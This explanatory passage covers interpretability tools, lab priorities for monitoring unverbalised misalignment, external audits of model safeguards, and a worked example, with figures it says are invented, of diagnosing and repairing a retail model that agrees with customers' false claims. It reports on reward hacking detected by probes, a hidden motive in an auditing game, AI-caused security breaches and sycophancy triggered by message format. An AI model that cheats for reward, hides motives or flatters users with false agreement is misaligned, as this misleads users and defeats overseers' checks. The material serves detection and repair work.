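Conversation length matters as well as model size when using circuit-tracer. Hanna and colleagues warn that the number of active latents grows with input length, so a full graph of a long conversation can become too large to handle. Users can limit how many latents circuit-tracer traces, but this may leave out something important. Circuit-tracer also needs existing transcoders for the model, though other free libraries can train new sparse dictionaries.

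Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) introduced the J++ lens to improve on an earlier tool that estimates how an activation at one layer affects the words a model may later produce. The earlier tool averages these effects over many tokens, some of which add a lot of noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier tool, but they present the work as preliminary.

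### What laboratories have announced and published

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words. Lindsey (2026) announced the shift on December 3 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

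One reason for Anthropic's change is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A second reason is that recent incidents have increased the demand for explanations of what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The update sets priorities but doesn't show that the team can meet them. Anthropic's published record is mixed. Its researchers traced the Russian replies to faulty training data, but its investigation of the cybersecurity incidents found no single cause in training.

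OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, that Goodfire and three other organisations would independently examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. One of them, Transluce, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (cheating to obtain a reward). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they are not getting the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

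According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire is also backed by Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Readers should know about these connections when the findings come out, although they don't make Goodfire's assessment wrong.

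The November announcement marks the start of the work, so it is not evidence that Goodfire can explain OpenAI's models. Goodfire's published work on unwanted behaviour includes the Olmo investigation and a set of probes. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models' activations carry a clear signal during reward hacking, which lets the probes detect it as it happens. Such a probe could warn a developer that a model is cheating, but it wouldn't identify the training that taught the model to cheat.

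### The retailer's model from complaint to repair

The retailer has the old model, the updated model, a version saved between the two stages of training, and all the training data. Before starting, its engineers decide that a repaired model must agree with false claims at about the old rate of 5% and still confirm at least 95% of true claims. The results below for the saved version and the retrained models are invented, like the retailer's earlier figures.

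| Step | Result | Next decision | What would have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restore the old model for customers | 5% agreement | Investigate the update offline | A high rate would have pointed to the surrounding software |
| 2. Remove the warmth line from the update | 62% falls to 53% | Leave the line out and continue | A fall to about 5% would have ended the search |
| 3. Test the version saved before training on transcripts | 8% | Examine the transcripts | About 50% would have pointed to the customers' ratings |
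| 4. Count transcripts with a mistaken customer | 3 in 20,000 | Restore the missing disputes | A normal number would have required a wider search of the data |
| 5. Retrain from the saved version, with and without disputes | 6% with, 51% without | Check for hidden triggers | Two high rates would have meant another cause |
| 6. Repeat the test in the layout of the old transcripts | 23% | Correct the data again | About 6% would have allowed a release |
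| 7. Add disputes in that layout and retrain | 6% in both layouts | Release to a few customers | A high rate in either layout would have meant another search |

The engineers did not examine the model's internals in these steps. By step 4 they still didn't know whether the model had stopped detecting false claims or detected them and agreed anyway. The repair was to restore the disputes in either case, and retraining took only a day. Engineers can stop diagnosing when every remaining explanation leads to the same repair, as long as that repair is practical to try.

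Internal tools would have been useful if both retrained models had still agreed with about half of the false claims. The engineers would then have trained a probe to see whether the model detected false claims in the conversations where it failed. If the probe had worked on products left out of its training, they would have tried adjusting the later layers. If the probe had not worked, they would have looked for transcripts that taught the model to ignore the difference between true and false claims, starting with those that had the highest influence scores.

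They would probably have tried an NLA last, and only if they had run out of possible causes. In the auditing game where NLAs did best, Anthropic found that an auditor without access to the training data discovered the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. That success rate might justify the computing time when nobody has a better idea, but not when a day's retraining can test the leading explanation.

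Step 6 showed that the repair had only partly worked. The engineers had taken the restored disputes from emails, but the old transcripts began with an order number and a product name. The model had learned to correct customers in messages that looked like emails, but it still tended to agree when a message began with an order number. Customers who write from the retailer's order page send messages in that format. The original 400 test messages didn't use it, so releasing the model after step 5 would have brought back many of the complaints.

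Before the release, the engineers also check that the model still confirms true claims and answers ordinary questions as well as before. Another check, which takes little compute, uses a persona vector for sycophancy. If ordinary messages push the repaired model's activations further towards sycophancy than the old model's, the engineers should look for another trigger, even though the agreement rate is low.

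With 400 messages, a measured rate of 6% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 8%, so it is compatible with the old rate of 5%. The engineers release the model to a few customers for two weeks, and complaints stay at their former level. They then close the investigation and add both versions of the 400 messages to the tests that every future update must pass.
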